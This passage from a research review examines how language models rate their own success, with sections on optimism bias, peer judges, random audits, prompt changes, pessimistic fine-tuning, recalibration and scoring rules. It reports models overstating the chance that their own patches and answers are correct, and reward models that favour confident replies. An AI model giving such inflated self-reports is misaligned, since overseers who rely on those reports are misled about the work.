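This profit is zero for estimates of 70% and 30%, so the consistent optimist passes. For the startup's 70% and 15%, it is 0.033. Paleka and colleagues count a profit of 0.01 or more as a failure, which is about what estimates of 50% and 60% produce. By this standard, OpenAI's o1-mini failed the check on opposites for 58% of questions from prediction markets. The profit is never negative, and the researchers don't interpret it as optimism or pessimism.

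They also used questions with known answers to test whether consistent forecasters are more accurate, and the result depended on the consistency check. For conditional probabilities, the correlation between a forecaster's contradictions and its Brier score was 0.92 on prediction-market questions and 0.71 on questions from news articles, so forecasters with fewer contradictions tended to be more accurate. For opposites, the pair that OptimismBench uses, the correlation was 0.60 on the prediction-market questions and −0.36 on the news questions. The comparison included only a few forecasters, and part of the correlation arises because stronger models are both more consistent and more accurate.

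Making forecasts consistent doesn't necessarily make them better. A model can pass several of the consistency checks by answering 50% to every question. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to remove contradictions, the forecasts improved on the checks used in the adjustment, but their accuracy and their results on other checks did not reliably improve.

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of reconciling GPT-5.1's forecasts on related questions. A language model without special training removed every contradiction but made the Brier score 4% worse. A mathematical adjustment also removed every contradiction and improved the score by 3%. The best method, a model trained to read the forecaster's reasoning as well as its numbers, improved the score by 9% and removed most of the inconsistency, but its training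 required questions with known outcomes. Without the reasoning, the improvement was only about 3%.

If a model's estimates contradict each other, at least one of them is wrong. Consistency checks can therefore reveal errors in forecasts whose outcomes are still unknown, such as a forecast for 2028. Passing a check is much weaker evidence that the estimates are right, especially now that most models do very well on two common checks, as *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports.

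### Forecasts for oneself and for others

A more direct test of self-favour is to ask a model to estimate its own chance of succeeding at a task and another system's chance at the same task. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) uses this design, with the model estimating how likely a good or bad situation is for itself and for an unspecified other. Higher estimates for itself count as optimism when the situation is good and as pessimism when it is bad, so the test avoids the flaw in Skew. In a related test, the model is told that a business activity usually succeeds half the time, then estimates the chance of success under its own supervision. Any answer above 50% counts as an illusion of control.

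Both tests can mistake ability for bias, since a capable model may be right to expect better results than average. A researcher can remove differences in ability by having two systems forecast for themselves and for each other, then comparing the average self-forecast with the average forecast for the other system, as with the agents that rated each other's patches. This comparison doesn't require outcomes, but it can't detect optimism that the two models share.

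*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) also used known outcomes. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 proposed 288 changes to machine-learning programs, half meant to improve the program's score and half to worsen it. These three models and two others predicted the score after each change. For each change, the researchers calculated how far a model's forecast exceeded its usual forecast for a result of that size, and compared this with the same figure for the other four models. This controls for the quality of the change and each model's general optimism.

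The models rated their own ideas higher by only 0.01 standard deviations of the actual results (95% interval −0.06 to +0.08). They were not optimistic in general either. All five underestimated the size of both improvements and declines.

A model may be able to predict its own success better than an outsider can. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk, But Struggle to Predict Which Collaboration Protocol*, asked gpt-oss-120b to predict whether it would solve each of a set of competition mathematics problems. Its predictions had an AUROC of 0.859. Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 27B predicted gpt-oss's success on the same problems with AUROCs of 0.743 and 0.768, about the same as the problems' published difficulty levels gave. The difference could reflect self-knowledge, but gpt-oss may instead be better at judging mathematics problems. It also gave no usable estimate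 for 22% of the problems.

Other comparisons found no such advantage. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) had five models predict whether answers from five models were correct, and the models were not consistently better at predicting their own. In Blandfort and Pawar's study, models that saw records of their own past behaviour predicted their behaviour with a correlation of 0.19, while Claude Sonnet 4 predicted it from the same records with a correlation of 0.28. An outside forecast based on a good record of a model's past work may therefore be at least as useful as the model's own.

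### Judges that make the same mistakes

For open-ended work, researchers often use other models' ratings as the standard. In *Agents-as-Peers* (2026), 12 models wrote 420 questions, answered them, and rated their own and each other's answers. Most rated their own answers higher than the other models did. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the other models' ratings correlated with accuracy at 0.90, compared with 0.54 for self-ratings. The other models' ratings were therefore a much better guide to which models were more accurate, but the correlation doesn't show whether those ratings were too high.

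Judges can share the optimism of the model they are rating. GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini 3 Pro overrated each other's patches almost as much as their own, so a researcher who treated the other model's ratings as correct would have found almost no bias. People show a similar optimism about others. According to *Crowds Believe in You* (2026), online prediction markets overestimate how often people achieve their own goals, even though the traders are betting on someone else.

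A researcher also cannot assume that an answer is right just because a model keeps giving it. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) describes a small test in which three Claude models answered 48 hard science questions ten times each. Claude Opus 4.7 was the most consistent, with 94% average agreement between its answers, but its most common answer was right only 58% of the time. The less consistent Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 63% of the time.

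### Checking a random sample

When checking is possible but expensive, the best option is usually to check a few cases chosen at random. Suppose an agent has rated its success on 1,000 tasks, and the ratings average 80%. A developer draws 50 of the tasks at random, has an expert check them, and finds that 30 succeeded. The estimated success rate is 60%, and the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50) = 0.136, or about 14 points

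The true rate is probably between 46% and 74%, so the agent's positive bias is probably between 6 and 34 points. Fifty checks are enough to show that the agent is too optimistic, but not to measure the bias precisely. Halving the margin of error would take four times as many checks.

The cases to check have to be drawn at random, because cases that users complain about contain too many failures, and cases that are easy to check are probably also easier to do. For open-ended work, where the expert's judgement serves as the outcome, the expert should not see the agent's rating before judging the work.

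The audit ignores the ratings of the 950 unchecked tasks. Angelopoulos and colleagues developed a way to use them, which *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) describes. The checked cases show how far the ratings are from the outcomes, and the researcher uses this error to correct the average rating of the unchecked cases:

estimate = average rating of unchecked cases + (success rate of checked cases − average rating of checked cases)

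If the unchecked ratings average 80% and the 50 checked ones average 78%, the estimate is 80 + (60 − 78), or 62%. This is higher than the audit's 60% because the agent rated the checked tasks slightly lower than the rest, which suggests the sample included slightly too many hard tasks.

The agent's overconfidence does not distort the estimate here. If every rating were 20 points lower, both averages would fall by 20 points and the estimate would stay at 62%. The margin of error, however, depends on how well the ratings separate successes from failures. Suppose the agent rates half the tasks at 95% and half at 65%, and succeeds at 85% of the first group and 35% of the second. Using the ratings then lowers the margin from 13.6 points to 12.0, as if the expert had checked about 64 tasks instead of 50. If the same ratings had no relation to success, using them would raise the margin to 14.2 points.

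*PPI++* (2023) fixes this with a weight, λ, that the method chooses from the data:

estimate = success rate of checked cases + λ × (average rating of unchecked cases − average rating of checked cases)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 gives the plain audit. Poor ratings get a weight near zero. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for how many checked cases a study needs, and warns that counting predictions as checked outcomes makes researchers plan samples that are too small.

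A random audit doesn't work for forecasts that aren't due yet. Checking only those that resolve early can be badly misleading, because a question such as "Will the company release the product before 2028?" resolves early mainly if the answer is yes. A forecaster who gave every such question a 70% chance of yes would look underconfident until the deadline passed.

A small random sample can easily miss rare harms. If an expert checks 50 random actions and finds no harm, the true rate could still be almost 6%. A developer can instead have the expert check a larger share of the actions that the model rated as risky, and weight the results accordingly. Suppose a model rates 100 of 1,000 actions as risky, and the expert checks 40 of these and 40 of the other 900. If 10 of the 40 risky actions turn out to be harmful and none of the other 40 do, the best estimate is 25 harmful actions among the 100.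 But the other 900 could still include about 65 more. To narrow that range, the expert has to check more of the actions that the model did not rate as risky, because an optimistic model's mistakes would be among them.

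## Reducing the bias by changing the question

A developer without outcome data can still change how the model is asked for a rating. Many such changes lower the ratings, but they help the developer decide which work to check only if ratings fall further on failures than on successes and AUROC rises. In tests by Khullar and colleagues, rating patches in a new conversation lowered ratings more for failures and raised AUROC. Calibration improved when Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues moved answers to the user's turn, but they did not report AUROC. Cho and Koshiyama lowered GPT-5.4's estimates by warning it against optimism, but their scenarios were invented, so they could not check whether the lower estimates were more accurate.

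### Telling the reviewer to look for bugs

Kaddour and colleagues tried a second prompt for the agents that reviewed finished patches. The standard prompt asked for the chance that the patch was correct. The new one told the agent to find problems, such as edge cases and gaps, and report them before giving an estimate.

In one task, the agent had to fix how the book catalogue OpenLibrary handled an identifier in its search results. Its patch, which failed, added one line to put the identifier on the list of fields that a search fetches by default. The standard reviewer found this plausible and gave the patch an 85% chance of success. The reviewer looking for bugs gave it 25%, because it traced the data further and found that a later function would still leave the identifier out of the results.

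Looking for bugs doesn't always work so well. Another patch, meant to fix an error in a login service, also failed. The standard reviewer had given it 92%, and the reviewer looking for bugs reported only minor concerns and gave it 85%.

The table shows the results over all 100 tasks, with the standard prompt's figure first.

| Model | ECE | AUROC | Average drop on successes | Average drop on failures |
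|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.42 → 0.30 | 0.58 → 0.55 | 11 points | 12 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.66 → 0.53 | 0.51 → 0.57 | 5 points | 18 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.24 | 0.55 → 0.64 | 8 points | 16 points |

Calibration improved for all three models, and the share of failed patches rated 70% or higher fell from 72% to 45%. But GPT's ratings fell by almost the same amount on successes and failures, so subtracting about 12 points from each rating would have had about the same effect as the new prompt. A simple rule fitted to the known outcomes reduced GPT's ECE to 0.01 without requiring a second review. Kaddour and colleagues don't mention testing the rule on new tasks, so the error would probably be higher in practice.

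For Gemini and Claude, ratings fell further on failures than on successes and AUROC rose, as would be expected if the reviewers were finding real faults. With only 100 tasks, however, the difference between the two drops was not statistically significant for either model (p = 0.18 for Gemini and 0.09 for Claude). Claude's AUROC of 0.64 was also no higher than that of the estimates it made before starting work, when there was no patch to review.

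Even with the bug-finding prompt, the ratings were less accurate than giving every task the base rate. Using the base rate would have produced Brier scores of 0.23 on GPT's patches, 0.17 on Gemini's and 0.20 on Claude's, while the ratings scored 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26. The review also cost more than twice as much, $0.52 per task instead of $0.23, because the agents took almost twice as many steps.

Kaddour and colleagues also see a benefit in the more varied judgements they got with the bug-finding prompt. The three models gave the same pass-or-fail forecast for 44% of tasks, compared with 87% when asked before the work, and 38% of those shared forecasts were right, compared with 13%. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because lowering every rating by the same amount would also push some below the 50% line and reduce the agreement.

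Faulty tests make the improvement in calibration even less certain. If 30% of the tasks are defective, as in the earlier rough calculation, the true success rates would be about 65% for GPT, 52% for Gemini and 57% for Claude. The average ratings with the bug-finding prompt were 61%, 62% and 47%, respectively. Gemini's ratings would still be too high on average, but GPT's would be slightly too low and Claude's would be 10 points too low.

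### Combining two estimates

A developer who has one estimate from before the work and another from afterwards can combine them without asking anything new. Kaddour and colleagues tried the average, the lower and the higher of the two. The table compares the lower and the higher estimates with the standard review alone.

| Rating | GPT, ECE | GPT, AUROC | Gemini, ECE | Gemini, AUROC | Claude, ECE | Claude, AUROC |
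|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard review | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| Lower of the two | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.54 |
| Higher of the two | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.65 |

Taking the lower estimate improved ECE clearly for GPT and Claude but barely for Gemini, and AUROC stayed about the same. Kaddour and colleagues note that when the two estimates disagree, the more cautious one is usually correct. This would be expected on tasks that mostly fail, even if the second estimate were a random number. Taking the lower estimate can also never raise the average rating.

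Taking the higher of the estimates made before and after the work worsened calibration for all three models, but it gave GPT and Claude their best AUROC of any method in the study. With this method, a task gets a low rating only if the model had doubts both times, and such doubts may be more reliable. The gain could also be chance, since the intervals for the single estimates extend about 0.12 either way. If it is real, a developer who chose a method by its ECE would discard the ratings that best separate successes from failures. A developer who has data on which tasks succeeded could keep the higher estimate and correct its level afterwards.

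### Asking for confidence without the answer

Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, separated the rating from the work. They tested three models from 2024 on sets of ten multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology, at high-school, college and expert level. In one request, the model read the ten questions and estimated how many it could answer correctly. In another, it answered them.

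The usual method differs in two ways. The model answers one question at a time, and it gives its confidence together with its answer. Xu and colleagues therefore also included a version in which the model answered ten questions and estimated its score in the same reply. The table shows average ECE over the nine combinations of subject and level, calculated from their results for each, and then ECE for college biology alone.

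| Model | Rating with each answer | Score estimated with the answers | Score estimated separately | College biology, rating with each answer | College biology, score estimated separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4o | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

For Llama and Claude, nearly all the improvement came from separating the two requests, since estimating a score alongside the answers helped little or made things worse. For GPT-4o, about half came from the change to sets of ten. Xu and colleagues suggest that producing an answer dominates the model's reasoning, so the model defaults to a standard level of confidence. The ownership effect is another possible explanation, because a model that has not answered yet has no answer of its own to favour.

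The largest gains were on expert questions. On college biology, where Llama and Claude answered about 90% of the questions correctly, their almost perfect calibration became much worse. Ratings can't exceed a 90% success rate by more than 10 points on average, so an ECE of 0.17 means that many of the new estimates were too low. Subtracting a constant also makes estimates too low when the next set of tasks is easier.

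Llama's and Claude's estimates also stayed at roughly the same level however well the models did, which again suggests that the separate request mainly lowered the estimates. GPT-4o's estimates followed its accuracy more closely than before, so for that model the separate request seems to have added some information about which sets were hard. Each estimate covers a whole set of ten answers, so it can't show which of them is wrong.

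### Personas and instructions to be cautious

Xu and colleagues also told the models to answer as a particular kind of person. The models stated more confidence as an expert and less as a layperson, while their accuracy stayed about the same. They also stated more confidence as an Asian person than as a person of another race, and less as a woman than as a person of another gender. If two personas are equally accurate but differ in average confidence, at least one must be overconfident or underconfident on average. A developer could find a persona whose confidence happened to match the success rate on one set of questions, but would have no reason to expect a match on the next.

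A more direct approach is to tell the model to be careful. In *SteerConf*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2025) tried instructions of different strengths on older models. When they told GPT-3.5 to avoid giving wrong answers with high confidence, its average confidence fell by less than 2 points on each of seven question sets. An instruction to avoid giving right answers with low confidence, which should have had the opposite effect, also lowered it slightly. Average confidence fell substantially, by 15 to 26 points, only when they told the model to be very cautious and to "give low confidence on almost all of the answers".

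Such an instruction can do more than lower every rating by the same amount, even though it contains no hint about which answers are wrong. On a counting task, GPT-3.5 had been giving 100% to answers of which only about half were right, and its ratings were no better than guessing at separating right answers from wrong ones. With the blunt instruction, answers it still rated 100% were right about 90% of the time, and those it rated 10% were right about 10% of the time. When nearly all ratings are tied at the top of the scale, pushing them down can separate them and reveal information that the ties had hidden.

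Zhou and colleagues' full method asks each question five times, with instructions from very cautious to very confident, and combines the replies:

rating = average confidence × share of replies with the most common answer × 1/(1 + s/m)

Here m is the average of the five confidence ratings and s is their standard deviation. Suppose the ratings are 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 100%, and four of the five replies give the same answer. The average is 80%, the share is 0.8 and the last factor is 0.85, so the combined rating is 54%. The factors after the first are never greater than 1, so the formula can only lower the average, and the reduction is largest when the replies disagree.

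With step-by-step reasoning, this raised average AUROC from 0.56 to 0.75 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.58 to 0.77 for Llama 3. Much of the gain probably comes from comparing several answers, not from the wording. On five of the question sets, asking GPT-3.5 the same question repeatedly and measuring how often its answers agreed gave an AUROC of 0.73, close to the 0.75 from varied instructions. The varied instructions helped Llama more (0.75 against 0.65). The method also overcorrected in places. Llama's ECE, already low at 0.08 on questions about business ethics and sport, rose to 0.14 and 0.11 respectively.

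Stated confidence may be easy to change because it depends on more than the chance of being right. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers altered models' internal activity only while the models were stating their confidence, not while they were solving the problem. The stated confidence rose and fell almost in proportion to the alteration. Kumaran concludes in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) that stated confidence mainly reflects how ready a model is to commit to an answer, while token probabilities follow correctness more closely. Telling a model to be cautious could make it less ready to commit without improving its information about the answer.

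### Too little confidence after criticism

A prompt that asks for faults could also make a model doubt good work. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) studied how models respond to disagreement. Its main tests used Google's Gemma 3 12B, which chose between two possible latitudes for a city. A second message then reported another model's answer and accuracy, from 50% to 100%, and invited Gemma to choose again. Some versions showed Gemma its first answer, while others replaced it with "xx".

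The other model did not exist, and the researchers assigned its advice. They took Gemma's confidence from its token probabilities, after adjusting these to match its accuracy, and compared it with the confidence that probability theory recommends. Suppose Gemma is 80% sure of one option and an adviser with 70% accuracy picks the other. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should become

0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63

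This is a drop of 17 points. When Gemma's first answer was hidden, opposing advice moved its confidence on average 2.6 times as far as it should have. In this example, that would lower its confidence to about 36% and make Gemma switch its answer. Supporting advice moved its confidence only 1.1 times as far as it should have.

The table shows how far Gemma's final confidence in its first choice was above or below the recommended level.

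| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 points | +21 points |
| Agrees | +5 points | +9 points |
| Disagrees | −30 points | +9 points |

Seeing its own answer made Gemma overconfident even without advice. Gemma changed its choice 33% of the time when the answer was hidden and 13% when it was visible. Simple copying doesn't explain this, because on a trivial task Gemma usually abandoned a visible answer that the researchers had replaced with a wrong one. When they attributed the visible answer to another model, seeing it no longer made Gemma less likely to change its choice. This ownership effect from a change of label is larger than the ones Chae and colleagues or Khullar and colleagues found.

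The severe underconfidence appeared only when the first answer was hidden. When the answer was visible, as it is in an ordinary conversation, the two errors partly cancelled and left Gemma slightly overconfident on average. But a developer who hides authorship to remove the ownership effect, and also tells the model that someone has found a fault, would combine the two conditions that produced the most underconfidence.

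The experiment compares Gemma's response to advice with an ideal response given the adviser's stated accuracy, not with outcomes. Every question appeared with both agreeing and opposing advice, so the advice carried no real information about the answer. The experiment therefore shows that Gemma gives opposing advice too much weight, but it doesn't show how Gemma's calibration would change with a real critic who is often right.

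Disagreement doesn't always reduce confidence, either. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025), ten models held 60 three-round debates and privately rated their chance of winning after each round. Only one side can win, so the two ratings should add up to 100%, but both sides expected to win. An opponent's arguments may lower a model's confidence less than simply being told that another model chose differently, though the two studies also differ in task, models and form of rating.

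### Pessimistic models

The corrections above try to make one rating more modest. A developer could instead try to make the model pessimistic in general, for example by giving it a personality in the prompt. This would be the closest equivalent of depressive realism. In *Judging with Personality and Confidence* (2026), models judged how relevant documents were to a search while playing different personalities. For most personalities, the effect on the reliability of the models' confidence depended on the model or the dataset. The results for Llama 3 8B are more informative about low confidence, because it often stated too little confidence even when it was right. It was better than larger models at giving low confidence to its wrong answers, but its overall balance between overconfidence and underconfidence was no better than theirs.

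Training can make a model pessimistic without any instruction to be. In *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning*, Milano and Marocco (2026) trained two open assistant models on 1,000 everyday situations to choose the action a depressed person might take, such as staying away from a party. They also trained a version on healthy choices. The depressed version continued "I feel" most often with "tired", and the healthy version with "grateful". On a standard depression questionnaire, the depressed version of Qwen 2.5 gave 88% of its probability to the depressed answers, compared with 13% for the healthy version. The study did not measure accuracy, confidence or calibration, so it can't show whether the depressed models judged themselves any better.

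In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on about 340 short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. One version learned reactions written as if by someone who believes they are incapable, and another learned reactions to the same events written as if by someone who believes they are capable. They then gave both versions 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, with "I don't know" as an extra option.

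Without the "I don't know" option, the two versions were about equally accurate. With it, the incapable version gave "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as much probability as the other version did on questions that both could answer correctly. The table compares the difference on those questions with that over all questions for three models, one of which the researchers trained three times.

| Model | Incapable version, questions both got right | Capable version, questions both got right | Difference | Difference over all questions |
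|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, first run | 9.8% | 3.1% | 6.7 points | 6.8 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, second run | 12.1% | 4.4% | 7.7 points | 7.1 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, third run | 12.9% | 3.7% | 9.2 points | 8.7 points |
| Qwen3 8B | 20.3% | 3.6% | 16.7 points | 15.8 points |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 14.7% | 3.6% | 11.1 points | 11.9 points |

The last two columns are nearly the same because the training raised "I don't know" by about the same amount on the questions the incapable versions got right and the ones they got wrong. If these versions had become better at identifying questions they couldn't answer, "I don't know" would have risen much more on the ones they got wrong, and the difference over all questions would be clearly larger than the difference on those they got right.

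Other tests gave similar results. On a scale from 1 to 9, the incapable versions rated their confidence 0.7 to 2.3 points lower than the capable ones did, while their accuracy on a separate set of factual questions was at most 4 percentage points lower. Models trained on the reactions of someone who believes they are worthless lost about as much confidence, so the loss seems to come from a negative outlook in general rather than from a judgement about ability. The incapable versions were also 9 to 14 percentage points more likely to stop trying after being told that an answer was wrong.

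These figures compare a pessimistic version with an optimistic one rather than with the original model, so part of each gap may come from extra confidence in the optimistic version. Wu and colleagues did not compare the stated confidence with outcomes. No published study seems to have trained a model to be pessimistic and then measured both its calibration and its AUROC. Such a test would need easy tasks as well as hard ones, for the same reason that the button experiments needed sessions with real control.

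## Correcting self-ratings with outcome data and training

Besides changing the prompt, a developer who knows how past tasks turned out can fit a rule that corrects the model's ratings afterwards, or train the model to give better ones. The usual post-training methods don't reward accurate ratings, and they tend to make the ratings worse.

### How post-training inflates ratings

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared the base and post-trained versions of their six open models on MMLU. They ran the post-trained versions twice, once with the base models' plain prompt and once in the normal chat format, to separate the effect of training from that of the format. The table shows the ECE for each form of rating, averaged over the six models.

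| Form of rating | Base model | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-token probability | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Probability of "true" | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Words | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.61 |

For answer-token probabilities, post-training raised ECE by 0.13, and the chat format added another 0.03. Accuracy also rose, from 68% to 72% with post-training and then to 73% with the chat format. The effect on calibration varied widely between models. Post-training raised Gemma 3 4B's ECE from 0.06 to 0.38, but Llama 3.1 70B's only from 0.06 to 0.08.

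The answer-token probabilities can't be too high on average, because the probabilities of the four options add up to at most 100% and exactly one option is right. The post-trained models instead gave too much probability to one option and too little to the others. The base models' stated percentages already had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.39, so post-training can't be the only reason models state percentages that are too high.

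*Why Language Models Hallucinate* explains why the token probabilities of base models are usually well calibrated. The first stage of training penalises a model for giving a low probability to the text that came next. If the model's high probabilities were all somewhat too high, lowering them would reduce the penalty, and training tends to find such simple improvements. Post-training optimises for other objectives, so it doesn't correct miscalibration in this way.

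One of those goals is to produce replies that people like. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose the better of two replies, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Training then makes the assistant more likely to write replies that the reward model scores highly. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether stating more confidence is enough to raise a reply's score. They made two copies of the same reply and added a random confidence rating to each, from 7 to 10 on one copy and from 0 to 3 on the other. The reward models consistently scored the more confident copy higher, even when people had rejected the reply.

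Training on such rewards makes high confidence more likely whether or not the answer is good. Leng and colleagues also tested this explanation by further training the reward model to give higher scores to high confidence on replies that people had chosen and to low confidence on replies that they had rejected. Assistants trained with the new reward model had better calibration and higher AUROC than assistants trained on the same prompts with the old one. For Llama 3 8B on school mathematics problems, ECE was 6 points lower and accuracy was 3 points higher than after standard training.

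*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes another cause, which is that most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so guessing always beats admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that the paper examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The paper suggests that the instructions should state a confidence threshold t and that each wrong answer should cost t/(1 − t) points. The expected score for answering is then

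p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

where p is the chance of being right. This is positive only if p is above t. With a threshold of 90%, a mistake costs 9 points.

Right-or-wrong scoring explains guessing better than it explains high percentages, because the score doesn't depend on the percentage. But training can still change ratings that the reward ignores. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 7B with a right-or-wrong reward on questions that require combining facts from several texts. Afterwards it answered 63% of the questions correctly, with an ECE of 0.37, a Brier score of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. A model that gave every answer 100% would get the same figures. The base model was already very overconfident, but training removed what little information its ratings had contained, lowering the AUROC from 0.54 to 0.50.

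### Recalibration

Recalibration leaves the model as it is and adjusts its ratings by a rule fitted to known outcomes. The most common rules use log-odds. For a rating c, written as a fraction,

logit(c) = log(c / (1 − c))

This is zero for a rating of 50%, positive above it and negative below it. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a number T:

logit(new rating) = logit(c) / T

Platt scaling multiplies them by a slope a and adds a constant b:

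logit(new rating) = a × logit(c) + b

When T is greater than 1, temperature scaling moves every rating towards 50%, but it can't move a rating from one side of 50% to the other. The agent in the earlier example rated half its tasks at 80% and half at 60% but succeeded at only 40% of the first half and 20% of the second, so temperature scaling could at best bring both ratings down to about 50%. Platt scaling with a = 1 and b = −1.79 divides the odds by six, which turns 80% into 40% and 60% into 20%.

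A more flexible method, isotonic regression, uses no fixed formula. It finds the staircase-shaped curve that best fits the outcomes without falling as the original rating rises.

To apply any of these methods, the developer collects ratings and outcomes for a set of tasks and chooses the values, such as a and b, that best fit the outcomes. The developer then applies the rule to new tasks and measures the error. Ratings of exactly 0% or 100% have infinite log-odds, so the developer must first replace them with values such as 0.5% and 99.5%.

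These corrections don't make the model better at telling successes from failures. AUROC, which measures that ability, depends only on the order of the ratings, so a correction that keeps the order leaves it unchanged. Temperature scaling always keeps the order, and Platt scaling does so whenever its slope is positive. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), the fitted slope was positive for all 22 combinations of model and task. Isotonic regression can turn different ratings into ties, which may change AUROC slightly, but it never reverses the order of two ratings.

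Recalibration can therefore produce an excellent ECE from ratings that barely predict success. If the ratings have no relation to success, the best slope is about zero, and every task gets the base rate as its predicted chance of success. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, a simple rule, Platt scaling, calibrated GPT's ratings better than the bug-finding prompt did, but it would have left the ratings' low AUROC unchanged.

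### When the tasks or the model change

In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) tested recalibration on five small open models and three sets of mathematics problems. Llama 3.1 8B solved 35% of the hardest set, GSMHard, and the average probability of its answer tokens had an expected calibration error of 0.62. Temperature scaling of the token probabilities reduced this error to 0.09, and isotonic regression reduced it to 0.06.

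Fifty examples were often enough for a large improvement. The hard set needed fewer than the easier ones, because a small sample of easy problems may contain too few confident mistakes to estimate the overconfidence. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) also found that a correction fitted to one sample works on new data of the same kind.

Ma and colleagues then applied the corrections to problems or models that had not been used to fit them. GSM8K is easier than GSMHard. Llama solved 82% of GSM8K and 35% of GSMHard, while Qwen3 4B solved 94% and 70%. In the table, a plus sign means the correction made calibration worse.

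| Correction fitted on | Used on | ECE without correction | Change with isotonic regression | Change with temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, GSM8K | Llama, GSMHard | 0.62 | −0.21 | −0.08 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | Qwen, GSMHard | 0.30 | −0.03 | −0.05 |
| Llama, GSMHard | Llama, GSM8K | 0.17 | +0.19 | +0.21 |
| Qwen, GSMHard | Qwen, GSM8K | 0.06 | +0.24 | −0.01 |
| Llama, GSM8K | Qwen, GSM8K | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
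| Qwen, GSM8K | Llama, GSM8K | 0.17 | +0.46 | +0.66 |
| Llama, GSMHard | Qwen, GSMHard | 0.30 | −0.19 | 0.00 |
| Qwen, GSMHard | Llama, GSMHard | 0.62 | −0.53 | −0.32 |

When the problems got harder, the old correction still helped, but most of the overconfidence remained. When the problems got easier, it usually overcorrected, as subtracting 40 points did in the earlier example.

Reusing a correction on a different model could be worse. Temperature scaling fitted to Qwen's results on GSM8K raised Llama's ECE to about 0.82. Llama had solved 82% of these problems, so ratings close to zero would produce this error. Qwen's token probabilities were nearly all close to 100%, and fitting them took a temperature of 3.9, compared with 1.8 for Llama's own. The higher temperature probably flattened Llama's probabilities far too much. A developer who switches to a new model should therefore fit the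 correction again.

*Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports a similar limit for Mistral 7B. The model's high ratings were still too high after temperature scaling when the data differed from those used for fitting.

If only the success rate has changed, the developer may not have to start again. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) points to statistical research on this case. The standard correction multiplies the odds of each rating by the ratio between the new and old odds of success:

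new odds = old odds × [s′/(1 − s′)] / [s/(1 − s)]

Here, s is the old success rate and s′ is the new one. In the earlier example, the corrected ratings of 40% and 20% came from tasks with a success rate of 30%. For the easier tasks, which had a success rate of 70%, the formula changes these ratings to 78% and 58%, close to the two groups' actual success rates of 80% and 60%. The method assumes that successes and failures each get the same spread of ratings as before. The developer needs only the new success rate, which a small random audit can estimate.

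A fitted rule can improve discrimination if it uses information besides the self-rating. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) fit a simple predictor to features of an agent's whole run, including its overall course and the stability of individual steps. Such a predictor can rank two tasks differently from the agent, but its output is an outside judgement of the agent's work rather than a corrected self-rating.

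### A reward for honest ratings

Training can change the ratings themselves. This requires a reward that is highest when the model states its true chance of being right. A squared-error penalty has that property, which is why the Brier score is a proper scoring rule. For any true chance p and stated chance q, the expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = q² − 2pq + p = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The model's rating affects only the first term, which is smallest when q = p. Overstating the chance by 10 points increases this term by the same amount as understating it by 10 points.

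Not every reasonable-looking penalty works. If the penalty were the plain distance between rating and outcome, the expected penalty would be

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = p + q(1 − 2p)

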